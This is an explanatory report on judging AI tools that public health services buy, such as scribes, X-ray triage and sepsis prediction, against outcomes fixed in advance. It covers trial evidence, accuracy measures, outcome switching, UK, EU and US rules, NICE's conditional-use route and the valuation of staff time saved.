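# Prespecified outcome evaluation for AI tools bought by public health services

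## What does it mean to judge a bought AI tool by outcomes fixed in advance?

Prespecified outcome evaluation means judging a product or treatment by results chosen and written down before any data came in. Drug researchers have more or less followed this practice for two decades. Public health services have reason to do the same, because they now buy artificial intelligence (AI) tools that write clinical notes, sort patients by urgency or predict who will fall ill. A supplier can often show that such a tool is accurate, but an accurate tool may not shorten waits or prevent deaths in the service that bought it.

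A prespecified outcome is a result whose measure, time point and target the buyer fixes before anyone sees the data. For example, a hospital might predict that the median time from chest X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis will fall by at least ten days in the first twelve months. It can then find out whether that prediction was wrong. "Faster diagnosis" would not qualify because it doesn't specify how or when speed will be measured, or how much it must improve.

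### Three kinds of tool, and how a service buys them

An AI scribe, which England's National Health Service (NHS) also calls ambient voice technology, turns the sound of a consultation into a draft clinical note. After a general practitioner (GP) talks to a patient about a painful knee, for example, the draft is on the screen for the GP to correct. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) describes the spread of these scribes through general practice, outpatient clinics and emergency departments.

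A triage tool sorts patients, referrals or scans by urgency or destination. The chest X-ray software qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, marks images that look abnormal and can alert radiologists to read those first. Five NHS trusts, the public bodies that run English hospitals, took part in a trial of this triage function.

A risk-prediction tool estimates a patient's chance of a future event. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American health records company Epic Systems, scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025.

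When a public health service buys an AI tool, it identifies a need, writes a specification, compares bids, signs a contract, switches the tool on (go-live) and some years later decides whether to renew. Outcomes should be set near the start of that sequence, as the NHS learned from its AI in Health and Care Award, which gave out more than £100 million between 2020 and 2024. Independent teams evaluated 13 of the most mature products, but NHS England, the health service's national body, reports that the programme commissioned those teams only after it had chosen the projects. By then the companies had settled their deployment plans, which sometimes limited the choice of sites, the scope for randomisation and the time for collecting data. NHS England now advises allowing at least two years for an evaluation across several sites, so a buyer who starts thinking about outcomes at go-live may not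 have results by renewal.

### Four levels of judgement

A tool can succeed or fail at four levels: the accuracy of its output, staff's use of it, the change in the process of care, and the change in patients' health or in costs. An AI scribe may produce correct drafts, the GP may keep using it, and typing time may fall, all without improving patients' health or reducing costs. Shand and Morris treat minutes saved as an intermediate step for this reason. Saving two minutes per consultation may leave a doctor less exhausted, which is valuable in itself, but it does not create another appointment unless somebody reorganises the clinic.

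*The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a review of shared health records, describes a chain from use of a system to information, decision, process and outcome, in which reaching one step does not guarantee reaching the next. Evaluators who write out such a chain for a particular tool call it a logic model. In a hypothetical example, if staff read 80% of a tool's alerts, change their plan after half of those, and the new plan helps one patient in four, then only one alert in ten helps a patient.

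One of the NHS evaluations dropped its planned comparison partly because clinicians were not using the tool's output to guide care. The team had planned to compare four sites that had a tool for analysing chest images with four that did not, but it recruited only two sites, which sent fewer images than expected. The evaluators instead planned to survey 60 clinicians about how they would use the tool.

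There is less published evidence for the later steps of the same chain. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) looked for peer-reviewed studies of 173 radiology products on the European market in March 2023, and graded them on a six-level scale that runs from technical performance to effects on society. It found no studies for 34% of the products and only studies of technical performance or accuracy for another 35%. The remaining 31% had studies at higher levels, though some of these showed only that radiologists read scans differently with the software. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) included only studies of tools in live use that had a comparison group, and found nine, none from a European service. Care processes such as time to antibiotics improved consistently. Four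 studies reported fewer deaths, but three of them were not randomised.

### Accuracy, in 1,000 patients

Since so many studies stop at accuracy, a buyer will meet its vocabulary first. The table below applies Wong and colleagues' results for the University of Michigan, a state university's hospital, to 1,000 patients. (The researchers counted hospital visits, so a patient who came twice counts twice.)

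| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raised a flag | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Tool raised no flag | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, is 25 of 41, or about 60%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 25 of 188, or 13%. A nurse who answers every flag therefore finds sepsis about once in seven or eight visits.

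The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It does not depend on the alert threshold the hospital chooses. Michigan's figure was 0.82. Suppliers like to quote the AUROC, but it is a poor guide to how useful an alert is on the ward. At Oregon Health & Science University the AUROC was 0.85, and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. At MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, it was 0.92, but only 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients, so a flag there was more likely to be right.

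Two choices by the researchers also affect the results in the table. First, they set the alarm threshold at each hospital so that the tool caught 60% of cases. A lower threshold would catch more cases but raise more false alarms, and a measure called net benefit combines these two effects into one number. Second, they left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, all of them patients the tool could not have helped.

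### One patient's journey

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs at five NHS trusts. Software read every image. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted the radiology department to the abnormal ones so that staff could report them first. For example, a sixty-year-old woman with a persistent cough, who will turn out to have lung cancer, might have her X-ray on one of those days.

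The software very probably marks the X-ray of a patient who is later diagnosed with lung cancer. It did so for 503 of 558 such patients, though this was an easy test because any abnormality counted. Staff respond to the alerts at least to some extent, since the median time to report an X-ray was 34 hours on days with alerts and 47 hours on other days.

Among patients who had a CT scan within two weeks, the median wait for the scan was eight days whether the alerts were on or off. The median time to a diagnosis of lung cancer was 44 days with the alerts and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stage of the cancers did not differ.

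Woznitza and colleagues think the likely reason is a lack of capacity, both to report images immediately and to arrange the tests that follow. Thirteen hours is short compared with a six-week wait. In an earlier, smaller study, members of the same team had radiographers report each X-ray immediately and send suspicious cases for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That study changed the whole pathway, whereas LungIMPACT changed only the order of the reading list. Because radiologists in both LungIMPACT groups saw the software's marks, a buyer also cannot learn from the trial whether reading with AI is better than reading without it.

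### What goes on paper

The investigators had named two primary outcomes, time to CT and time to diagnosis. A primary outcome is the one used to judge success or failure, and most evaluations are better off with a single one. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current standard for reporting randomised trials, ask for a full definition of it, which includes the variable measured, the form in which the analysis uses it (a final value, say, or a change from the start), the way of summarising it across patients, and the time point. A buyer should add a target. Woznitza and colleagues planned their trial around a ten-day reduction in time to diagnosis, which required 265 cancers in each group and therefore about 100,000 X-rays. A single trust with the same target will wait years for enough cases, and it is better to know that before signing the contract.

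Even a careful team can define an outcome too broadly. "Time to CT" included every later scan, even those for unrelated complaints, and the median was 53 days, longer than the time to diagnosis. The researchers had to add narrower analyses to interpret the result.

An evaluation should set a harm limit as well as the expected benefits. This is the level of a harmful effect that triggers a review, a pause or a stop. A tool that reorders a queue puts the people it moves down at risk. A trust might decide that if X-rays the tool hasn't flagged wait a day longer for a report than they did before, it will switch the alerts off until it knows why.

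Both kinds of promise need a baseline, which is the state of the service before go-live, and a comparator, which is the patients, staff or sites without the tool. Using only one can mislead. In an NHS evaluation of software for reading stroke patients' brain scans, the team planned a six-month baseline. Rates of thrombectomy, the removal of a clot through an artery, then rose, but the interim report could not establish whether the software was responsible or whether rates were rising across the country. The plan also included matched hospitals without the software, which can separate the two explanations. Study designs differ mainly in how well they make that comparison.

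### Why the choice has to come first

Suppose a service buys a tool that does nothing whatever, and afterwards checks twelve unrelated measures: length of stay, complaints, staff sickness and so on. It tests each at the 5% level, the usual convention, under which a useless tool still has a one-in-twenty chance of seeming to have an effect. Each measure then has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. The chance that all twelve do is 0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times:

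1 − 0.95^12 = 1 − 0.54 = 0.46

There is a 46% chance that at least one measure appears to show an effect by chance. With the two-sided tests that most researchers use, half of these false effects point towards harm, so the chance that at least one favours the tool is about 26%. Real hospital measures also tend to move together, which lowers both figures. Both remain far above 5%, which benefits anyone allowed to choose the measure after seeing the results.

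Chance is only part of the problem, because a tool can have a real effect on something that matters little. From the LungIMPACT results, a supplier free to choose its outcome could truthfully advertise reports thirteen hours faster, a result far beyond chance. How an outcome is defined can also change the result. At Michigan, 13% of the patients whom the sepsis model flagged had sepsis, but 2% of the individual scores that reached the same alarm setting were followed by sepsis within four hours. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding, in which the evidence of benefit ranged from strong to practically none.

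Drug trials suggest how much it matters to fix outcomes in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers did not have to declare their outcomes publicly, 17 showed a benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered in advance, two did. Twelve of those 25 showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which they could perhaps have reported as the main result had they not registered. Other things also changed around 2000, so the comparison cannot prove that registration caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin did check the obvious alternative explanation, that later trials used tougher comparators, and found placebos about as common in both periods.

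People do not always stick to the outcomes they declare. Prieto and colleagues estimate that the published primary outcome differs from the registered one in about a third of trials. They add that a difference does not prove bias, since a change can have good reasons, and one review in their survey judged only six of 123 well-documented trials to be at high risk of bias. Readers need to be able to see the change, its date and the reason for it. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, a study of 292 trials at German university hospitals, identified 41 in which the final registry entry matched the publication and only older versions of the entry showed the change. A buyer should therefore keep every dated version of its plan.

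### From drug trials to AI purchases

The practice became a rule in 2004. *Registering transparency*, a history of the World Health Organization's trial registry, attributes the change to lawsuits that year over the antidepressant Paxil, whose maker was accused of withholding unfavourable results, and to a September statement by the editors of eleven medical journals. The editors said they would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had entered it in a public registry before enrolling patients.

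Reporting standards for AI trials followed in September 2020, as additions to the existing standards for protocols (SPIRIT) and for results (CONSORT). *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out SPIRIT-AI, which has 15 extra items, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out CONSORT-AI, which has 14. According to *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, the median AI trial covered 90% of the CONSORT-AI items, but only 10 of 65 trials mentioned using the standard, and many left out the version of the algorithm. That omission is serious for a buyer, because if the supplier updates the software halfway through the year, the figures from before and after the update belong to different versions of the product.

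These standards are written for researchers and journals. A hospital that checks its own new tool as a service evaluation, which in the NHS needs no research approval, has no editor asking to see the plan, but it answers to taxpayers, and auditors may ask years later what the money bought. Woznitza and colleagues call the costs of X-ray prioritisation considerable and avoidable, and advise services to leave the function out. An auditor can use a finding like that to hold a trust to account only if the specification named the waiting time that the trust was paying to shorten.

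## What do the rules and guidance ask a public buyer to write down?

When an English hospital trust buys an AI tool, no binding rule requires it to name the waiting time or other patient outcome that the tool should improve. The trust and its supplier must write at length about what could go wrong, but statements of expected benefit are mostly voluntary. The fullest ones come from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are worth the money. NICE lets services use some unproven tools for a few years, provided someone collects evidence.

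### Permission to sell

Software that counts as a medical device needs a CE or UKCA mark before anyone can sell it in Britain. To get one, the manufacturer must show that the product is acceptably safe and does what the manufacturer intends, such as flagging abnormal X-rays. That leaves the buyer to judge whether patients then start treatment sooner, and whether spending the licence fee on an extra radiographer would have done more good. Antonissen and colleagues found that many radiology products reach the European market without a published study.

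NICE treated the two questions separately when it assessed contouring software, which outlines tumours and healthy organs on a scan before radiotherapy. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* lists nine such tools that hospitals could use while the companies gathered more evidence, but only once each had passed an NHS checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC). The existing evidence showed only that these nine might be worth buying. Hospitals could not use two other tools because they were still waiting for their CE or UKCA mark.

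In September 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which oversees medical devices in the UK, published a commission's proposals for regulating healthcare AI. In the foreword to the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs, a hospital doctor and a GP, write that any technology "has to prove its worth", with evidence of benefits and downstream consequences as well as safety. These are recommendations for a future framework, and until ministers act on them a buyer should not treat a mark as proof of benefit.

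### The safety file

Two national standards require written assessments of the harm a health IT system could cause. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the system into use, such as a trust or a GP practice. Under each, a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees a hazard log and a written case that the system is safe enough. For an AI scribe, one log entry might cover a draft note that leaves out a penicillin allergy. It would give the cause, the likely result, ratings for severity and likelihood, and the controls. The main control is usually that the doctor reads the draft before saving it.

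This is the most thorough statement of harms that an English buyer has to make, but its likelihood rating is a judgement made before go-live. Neither standard requires a trust to set a harm limit, meaning a measured rate at which it would switch the tool off. A trust can add one itself, for example by checking 500 notes a month and pausing the scribe if more than two omit an allergy. The safety file covers benefits only when a risk remains too high after every practicable control, because the officer must then judge whether the clinical benefit outweighs the risk.

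The DTAC, which the contouring tools had to pass, covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, data exchange with other systems, and ease of use. The supplier fills in the form and the buyer judges the answers. A product can pass even if no one has measured whether it helps patients or saves staff time.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) consists of a summary for boards, a longer document for chief information officers (third version, 29 July 2026) and a separate text on information governance (March 2026). NHS England presents the longer document as "key considerations", so it is advice and does not bind buyers. In January 2026 NHS England also set up a registry of scribe suppliers who certify their own compliance. Buyers can use the registry to rule out companies that cannot make this declaration, but a listing is not evidence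 that a product saves time. In August 2026 practices and trusts were already buying scribes, while NHS England was still developing its guidance on adopting them, where advice on evaluation and monitoring would naturally belong.

### Where benefits enter

The 2022 version of NICE's evidence standards framework comes closest to a prespecified evaluation. A company that follows it describes the expected effects on health, costs and staff compared with current care, supplies evidence for its claims, and agrees with the buyer how to measure use and performance over time. A buyer who turned those standards into contract terms would have most of what it needed, but would still have to choose a target. The framework is voluntary, so a supplier can ignore it without consequence unless the buyer has made it a condition of the bid.

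The Magenta Book, the UK Treasury's evaluation manual, has a supplement on measuring the impact of AI. The manual's general advice is to plan the evaluation before launch, write a logic model, collect a baseline and look for a credible comparator. The manual is written for government departments, and hospital trusts are not required to use it.

The Procurement Act 2023 has more force because it creates a legal duty. Before signing a contract worth more than £5 million, a public buyer in England must normally set at least three key performance indicators, publish them, and assess the supplier against them at least once a year. But the indicators measure how well the supplier performs the contract, so a trust can satisfy the Act with system uptime, speed of technical support and the number of staff trained. Many single-trust AI licences will also cost less than £5 million. A buyer can name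 the waiting time as one of its indicators, but few suppliers will want to be responsible for a result that also depends on how many scanners the hospital has.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on organisations that use AI systems, which it calls deployers. A hospital with a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor it, and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. Before first use, a public body that uses AI to triage emergency patients must also assess which groups the system could harm and set out what it will do if that happens. The Act does not require deployers to state what benefit the system should bring. The duties for systems like emergency triage were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and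 August 2028 at the latest, so a buyer needs to check which date is in force.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public hospital system, must follow the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on federal use of AI. For high-impact uses, which include diagnosing patients and assessing their risk, an agency must test the tool before deployment and write down its expected benefit, supported by specific metrics or a qualitative analysis. The agency must then monitor the tool, and stop using it if it cannot meet these requirements and has no waiver. Allowing a qualitative analysis leaves a sizeable loophole, since a paragraph about better care might be enough. Even so, this is the only rule in the table under which failing to state a benefit can end a tool's use.

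| Rule or guidance | Who must follow it | Stated benefit | Stated harms | Baseline or target | Later check | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | Supplier | Only to justify a high remaining risk | Yes, hazard log | No | Supplier updates the safety file | Breach of a national standard |
| DCB0160 | Trust or practice using the system | Only to justify a high remaining risk | Yes, hazard log | No | Buyer logs safety incidents | Breach of a national standard |
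| DTAC | Supplier completes, buyer judges | No test of benefit | Through DCB0129 | No | No outcome check | Product fails |
| NICE evidence standards | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Comparison with current care | Agreed plan | Nothing automatic |
| Magenta Book | Advice to departments | Yes | Yes, unintended effects | Yes | Yes | Nothing automatic |
| Procurement Act 2023 | Public buyers, contracts over £5 million | If the buyer chooses | If the buyer chooses | Targets for the supplier | At least yearly | Breach of a legal duty |
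| EU AI Act | Users of high-risk systems | No | Yes, for emergency triage by public bodies | No | Monitoring | Fines, if the member state applies them to public bodies |
| US memorandum | Federal agencies | Yes | Yes | No fixed target | Monitoring | Agency must stop, barring a waiver |

### Use now, evidence later

NICE's conditional route goes further than any of these because it names the results that must be measured. NICE launched it in 2022 as early value assessment and now calls it early-use assessment. The route is for products that might meet a pressing need in the NHS but have little evidence.

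The process begins with a scope, which defines the patients, the tools and the question. An outside academic group then reviews the evidence and usually builds a simple cost model. *NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025), written by members of one such group at the University of Exeter, puts the whole process at about six months, of which the outside group has nine weeks. The short timetable limits how thorough the review can be. Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, the group may rely on intermediate outcomes where final ones are scarce, and it need not appraise every study in full.

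A committee next considers whether the tool could plausibly meet the need and be good value, and whether the NHS can manage the risks of using it early, including financial risks. NICE wants more confidence at the start if a hospital could not recover its costs after the decision was reversed. Lovell and colleagues point out that money spent on training and on connecting new software to old systems can rarely be recovered, and that removing a tool can also cost money.

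The committee can then recommend using the tool while the company collects further evidence, doing more research before using it, or not using it. Under the first option a hospital may pay for the tool from its ordinary NHS budget, but under the second it needs company, research or other special funding. In September 2023 NICE recommended more research before hospitals used chest X-ray software for suspected lung cancer. The LungIMPACT trial later found that this kind of software did not speed up diagnosis.

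The conditional route permits buyers to pay for a tool but has no funding mandate requiring them to. NICE has since created a National HealthTech Access Programme that does have a mandate, "akin to that for medicines". Its first topics, announced in February 2026, include AI tools for identifying prostate and breast cancer. These seem to be the programs for examining tissue samples that NICE had in development by May 2026, not the tools for reading prostate scans.

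A conditional recommendation comes with an evidence-generation plan, which lists the outcomes that must be collected while the tool is in conditional use. The plan divides evidence gaps into essential and supporting ones. Under NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring*, the committee will not recommend a tool at the end of that period unless the company has filled the essential gaps. The same plan warns that it "is not a study protocol". It tells a company what to find out, but leaves others to decide the sample size, the analysis and the size of effect that would count as success.

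NICE normally allows up to three years to generate the evidence. Under its monitoring terms for one AI product, NICE contacts the company within six months of publishing the plan to confirm that agreements to generate the evidence are in place, and every year after that. The company should report new safety concerns and significant changes to the software. NICE can withdraw its guidance if the data are late or look unlikely to answer the question. Otherwise the company submits its results, and the tool becomes eligible for NICE's assessment for routine use. According to NICE, the new committee compares the tool with the health service as it is at that time, so a tool that improved on the care available in 2026 may be compared with better care in 2029.

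Lovell and colleagues doubt that the threat of withdrawal is enough. They note that the plans set no agreed quality standard for the data, and that a company that collects the data badly faces no clear consequence except a higher risk of rejection. Some drug makers failed to supply what they had promised under similar deals, and Lovell's group fears the same here. Using a tool before there is firm evidence moves the financial risk from the company to the NHS and to patients whose care the money would otherwise have bought, but if the tool works, patients get it some years earlier.

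NICE often recommends technologies conditionally. In *Learning While Using*, Wong and McArthur counted 12 assessments that NICE published between June 2025 and June 2026, covering 89 technologies, many of them not AI. NICE recommended 41 of the technologies for use with evidence generation, and only one assessment, on AI for heart ultrasound, ended without any positive recommendation. Wong and McArthur work for a consultancy in the field, and a single reviewer read the guidance, but the count is simple enough to trust. When a supplier says NICE has recommended its product, it may therefore mean only that NICE thinks the product is worth evaluating.

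### The prostate imaging draft

More than 56,000 men in England are diagnosed with prostate cancer each year, and over 10,000 die of it. An MRI scan is usually the first test. NICE chose AI for reading these scans as a topic because the reading takes time, its accuracy depends on the radiologist's experience, and radiologists are in short supply. In March, Littlewood, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), the outside assessors from the York Health Economics Consortium, set out to judge whether the tools were a good use of NHS money and to identify what was still unknown.

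NICE published its draft on 23 October 2026, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*. pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* names the five products that hospitals could use for two years: AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence and QP-Prostate. Two others, hProstate and mdProstate, need more research first. NICE had planned to issue the final guidance on 12 November, but on 2 December Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) still described it as a draft. The same article says NICE recommended the tools "following" a two-year evidence period, but that period has not started.

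During that time the companies must show how accurate the tools are in ordinary practice, and how they affect the number of biopsies, the wait for a biopsy and a diagnosis, radiologists' workload, and patients' outcomes. This list is much better than the one a buyer gets from the safety standards or the DTAC, because a tool that only reads scans well would not satisfy it.

A trust would need to define these outcomes more precisely before it could call them prespecified. A fall in the number of biopsies could mean that the software spared men a needless and unpleasant procedure, or that it missed cancers. A plan should therefore specify both the number of biopsies and the number of clinically significant cancers they find, along with the direction in which each should move. For the wait, a trust might specify the median number of days from scan to biopsy among men who need one, comparing the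 second year with the year before go-live. As in LungIMPACT, delays at a full clinic later in the pathway could cancel out any time the software saves.

Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that there is still little evidence for the tools. Rajan, who declares a company directorship and fees from several medical firms, wants to know whether the tools reduce diagnoses of slow-growing tumours that need no treatment, and whether they work equally well for different groups of patients. NHS England advises at least two years for an evaluation across several sites. That is a short time to answer these questions, and a company that takes the full six months to sign up its hospitals will have eighteen months left.

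### Waiting for the first review

In October 2025, three years after the route opened, Lovell and colleagues reported that no product had completed its evidence collection. They counted 21 assessments up to May 2025, 19 of which led to a recommendation for evidence generation, and expected the first reviews in 2026. Contouring software should be among the first AI tools reviewed, because NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* dates from September 2023 and allowed three years for evidence collection, a period that ended in September 2026.

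In May 2026 NICE again listed contouring, alongside AI for strokes and for fractures, as "awaiting development" with no publication dates, probably because it had lined them up for review. None of the AI guidance on that list appears to have moved from conditional use to a decision on routine use. So nobody yet knows how often a conditional tool proves worth keeping, or whether NICE will withdraw support from one that hospitals depend on. Some deadlines are also getting longer. NICE's methods allow more than three years only in exceptional circumstances, but pharmaphorum's *NICE backs five AI tools for bowel cancer screening* reports that NICE's March 2026 guidance on AI for spotting polyps during a colonoscopy gives the companies four.

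### Whose evidence is it?

The case of DERM suggests that a trust does not join an evaluation just by buying a conditionally recommended tool. DERM is software from Skin Analytics that assesses photographs of suspicious skin lesions, and NICE recommended it in May 2025 for three years of conditional use. NICE lists outcomes to measure, including the number of face-to-face appointments and biopsies, and names as the comparator a service in which dermatologists review photographs without DERM. Skin Analytics has to arrange the funding for the evidence.

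Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* states that only the company has a duty to generate evidence, and that sites take part only if they agree to. NICE's methods, however, permit use during the period only if the evidence in the plan "is being generated". The two statements are consistent if it is enough that evidence is being generated at some sites. But then a trust can use DERM for three years, stay within the guidance, and learn nothing about its effect on its own clinics. There is also little money to encourage more sites to take part. Lovell and colleagues found a single round of competitive public funding for the whole route, which had paid for seven projects.

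The list of outcomes can also change over time. In March 2026 NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging* moved the comparison of accuracy between DERM and dermatologists reading photographs from essential to supporting evidence. NICE published the change with its date, as a reader of a trial registry would want. Still, a hospital that signed up in 2025 expecting that comparison by 2028 can no longer count on it.

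The buyers' side has been more specific about harms. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises sites to consider having a clinician check DERM's decisions at first, before they let it work alone. For patients with black or brown skin, a clinician should check its decisions throughout the three years. The evidence so far shows similar accuracy in these patients, but skin cancer is less common among them. NICE's revised plan requires the company to measure accuracy in patients with the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its response to sunlight.

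NICE tells buyers to consider the coming review when negotiating contract length and licence price. A trust that signs for five years at the start of a two-year evidence period will still have three years to pay for when the evidence is due. A two-year contract would be better, with an option to extend that depends on the review and on outcomes the trust has chosen itself. The contract should also give the trust its own data, because the company's submission to NICE will probably pool results from many hospitals, and an average can hide a site where the tool had no effect.

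## How are expected benefits and harms turned into numbers?

Suppose a supplier tells a group of GP practices that its AI scribe saves two minutes per consultation. The practices cannot test this claim because it does not specify how long a note takes now, which doctors will save the time, or what they will do with it. Before signing, the practices need a baseline, one primary outcome, the smallest effect that would justify the price, limits on harm, and a date for deciding whether to keep the tool. Most of this is simple arithmetic, but agreeing on what the tool is for usually takes longer.

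### Following the two minutes

The Rapid Service Evaluation Team (RSET), a group from University College London, the Nuffield Trust and the University of Cambridge, published a logic model for scribes in February 2026. Shand and Morris describe a chain that starts with the service's inputs, which are the software, the training and any changes to how people work. The next steps are how staff use the scribe and what that use directly produces, such as shorter documentation time. The outcomes follow, and might be safer care, better records, less burnout, more capacity or staff who stay in their jobs.

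A buyer can put a number on each step from training to the outcome. The practices might record how many GPs finish the training, the share of consultations in which a GP uses the scribe and keeps its draft, the minutes spent on each note, and the outcome they wanted. If the scribe disappoints, these numbers help show why. Low use may mean poor training or a clumsy connection to the record system, while high use with no minutes saved suggests that the drafts need too much correction.

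Some staff who use AI scribes still write their own notes. The King's Fund's *Seizing a rare opportunity*, a July 2026 study of scribes in the NHS by a health policy charity, describes a paramedic who ran the scribe on a call and typed a separate summary alongside it, because the draft was wordy and did not sound like the paramedic's own notes. If success were measured by logins, that call would count as one. Documentation time may also rise at first while staff check the drafts, so measuring it in the first month could understate the product's benefit.

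Shand and Morris found that studies of scribes often use similar labels, such as "time in notes", but define and measure them differently. A buyer therefore has to write its own definition, specifying, for example, whether the measure includes letters or a note that the GP corrects the next morning. Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* describes plans for a common outcomes framework and a core dataset under a national support programme that runs to March 2028. A practice that adopts those definitions will be able to compare its results with others'.

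The baseline has to use the same measure as the later result. Oxford University Hospitals, an NHS trust, piloted scribes, and the health technology news site HTN (2026) afterwards quoted the verdict that staff "told us it saves them time". Staff opinion is good evidence of morale but weak evidence of time saved, since people who like a tool tend to overestimate how much time it saves them. Most record systems log when each user opens and closes a patient's notes. Three months of those logs from before go-live would cost little to collect, but nobody can collect them later if the system has deleted them.

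### Cash, capacity and relief

An AI scribe that saves two minutes on each of 20 consultations saves 40 minutes in total, but a GP with a spare two minutes between patients will probably use it to send a referral. If each patient now takes twelve minutes including the note, a four-hour clinic holds 20 patients, and it can hold 24 only if somebody rebooks it in ten-minute slots. The four additional patients will also need tests, letters and follow-up, and the clinic will overrun whenever the scribe saves less than its average.

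Saved time can save cash, release capacity or relieve staff, and a business case that confuses these benefits will overstate the cash savings. Cash is saved when a budget goes down because, for example, the practice cancels a typing contract or books fewer locums. Capacity is released when the same staff, on the same pay, see more patients. Staff are relieved when, for example, a GP who used to finish the notes at 7:30 pm now finishes at 6:50 pm.

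Public bodies usually call a benefit cash-releasing if it reduces a budget. College of Policing's *Appendix benefit types*, guidance for police forces, classes time savings as non-cash-releasing, meaning that economists can value them in pounds but they don't reduce a budget. In the NHS's own planning, *Estimated impact of the £10bn investment in NHS's technology* puts the expected benefits at £15.3 billion, mostly staff time, and for now counts none of the productivity savings as cash. They would become cash only if the NHS then spent less on staff or agencies.

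The other benefits still have value. The NHS's Health Economics Unit's *Valuing value instead of chasing cash* (2025) cautions against judging projects only by the money they release. One anaesthetist told the King's Fund that three consultants had been about to quit but changed their minds because they no longer had to stay until nine at night dictating letters. Replacing three consultants costs far more than a scribe. But this is an anecdote, and a single trust would struggle to show an effect on resignations within a year, so retention is a poor primary outcome however much the trust cares about it.

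Time saved by an AI tool can cost the hospital money. Many NHS hospitals receive a block payment, a fixed sum that does not grow with the number of patients. As the King's Fund points out, a hospital that uses the saved time to see more people then pays for more tests and treatment with no additional income. The patients and the region that plans their care benefit, but the hospital's deficit grows. The hospital and the region should agree before the purchase who will pay for the additional patients.

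What saved time turns into also depends on the setting. The King's Fund's participants expected emergency departments, call centres and ambulance services to turn it into shorter waits, and one London evaluation claimed a 4% rise in patients seen per emergency shift. In general practice, they thought the early gains were more likely to be less after-hours work and a better patient experience. York Health Economics Consortium's *Does saving healthcare professionals’ time really save money?* (October 2026) cites a Health Foundation study of what clinicians would do with one free hour. Direct patient care was the most common priority, but only 27% chose it, and 17% would have cut their overtime.

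Managers and doctors may therefore buy the same scribe for different reasons, and either group can later call it a success or a failure. A December 2026 report by the Health Innovation Network, which helps the NHS adopt new technology, recommends agreeing before go-live which benefits matter most. Patient Safety Learning's *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?* (2026) summarises the reasoning, which is that the agreement gives a service something to measure against.

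### The smallest effect worth paying for

York Health Economics Consortium works through the case of a tool that costs £25,000 a year and frees 1,500 hours of nursing time. At £50 an hour the time is worth £75,000, so the tool appears to save £50,000. That holds only if nurses put every freed hour to productive use. If they use a third of it, the value is 500 × £50 = £25,000, and the tool just covers its cost. The general rule is:

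share of time that staff must put to use = yearly cost ÷ (hours freed × value of an hour)

The rule is rough, and the consortium notes that the relationship is unlikely to be a straight line, since staff working at 90% of capacity may get more done than staff at 100%. It still gives buyers a good first question for a supplier, because a tool that breaks even only if 80% of the minutes it frees become useful work will almost certainly lose money.

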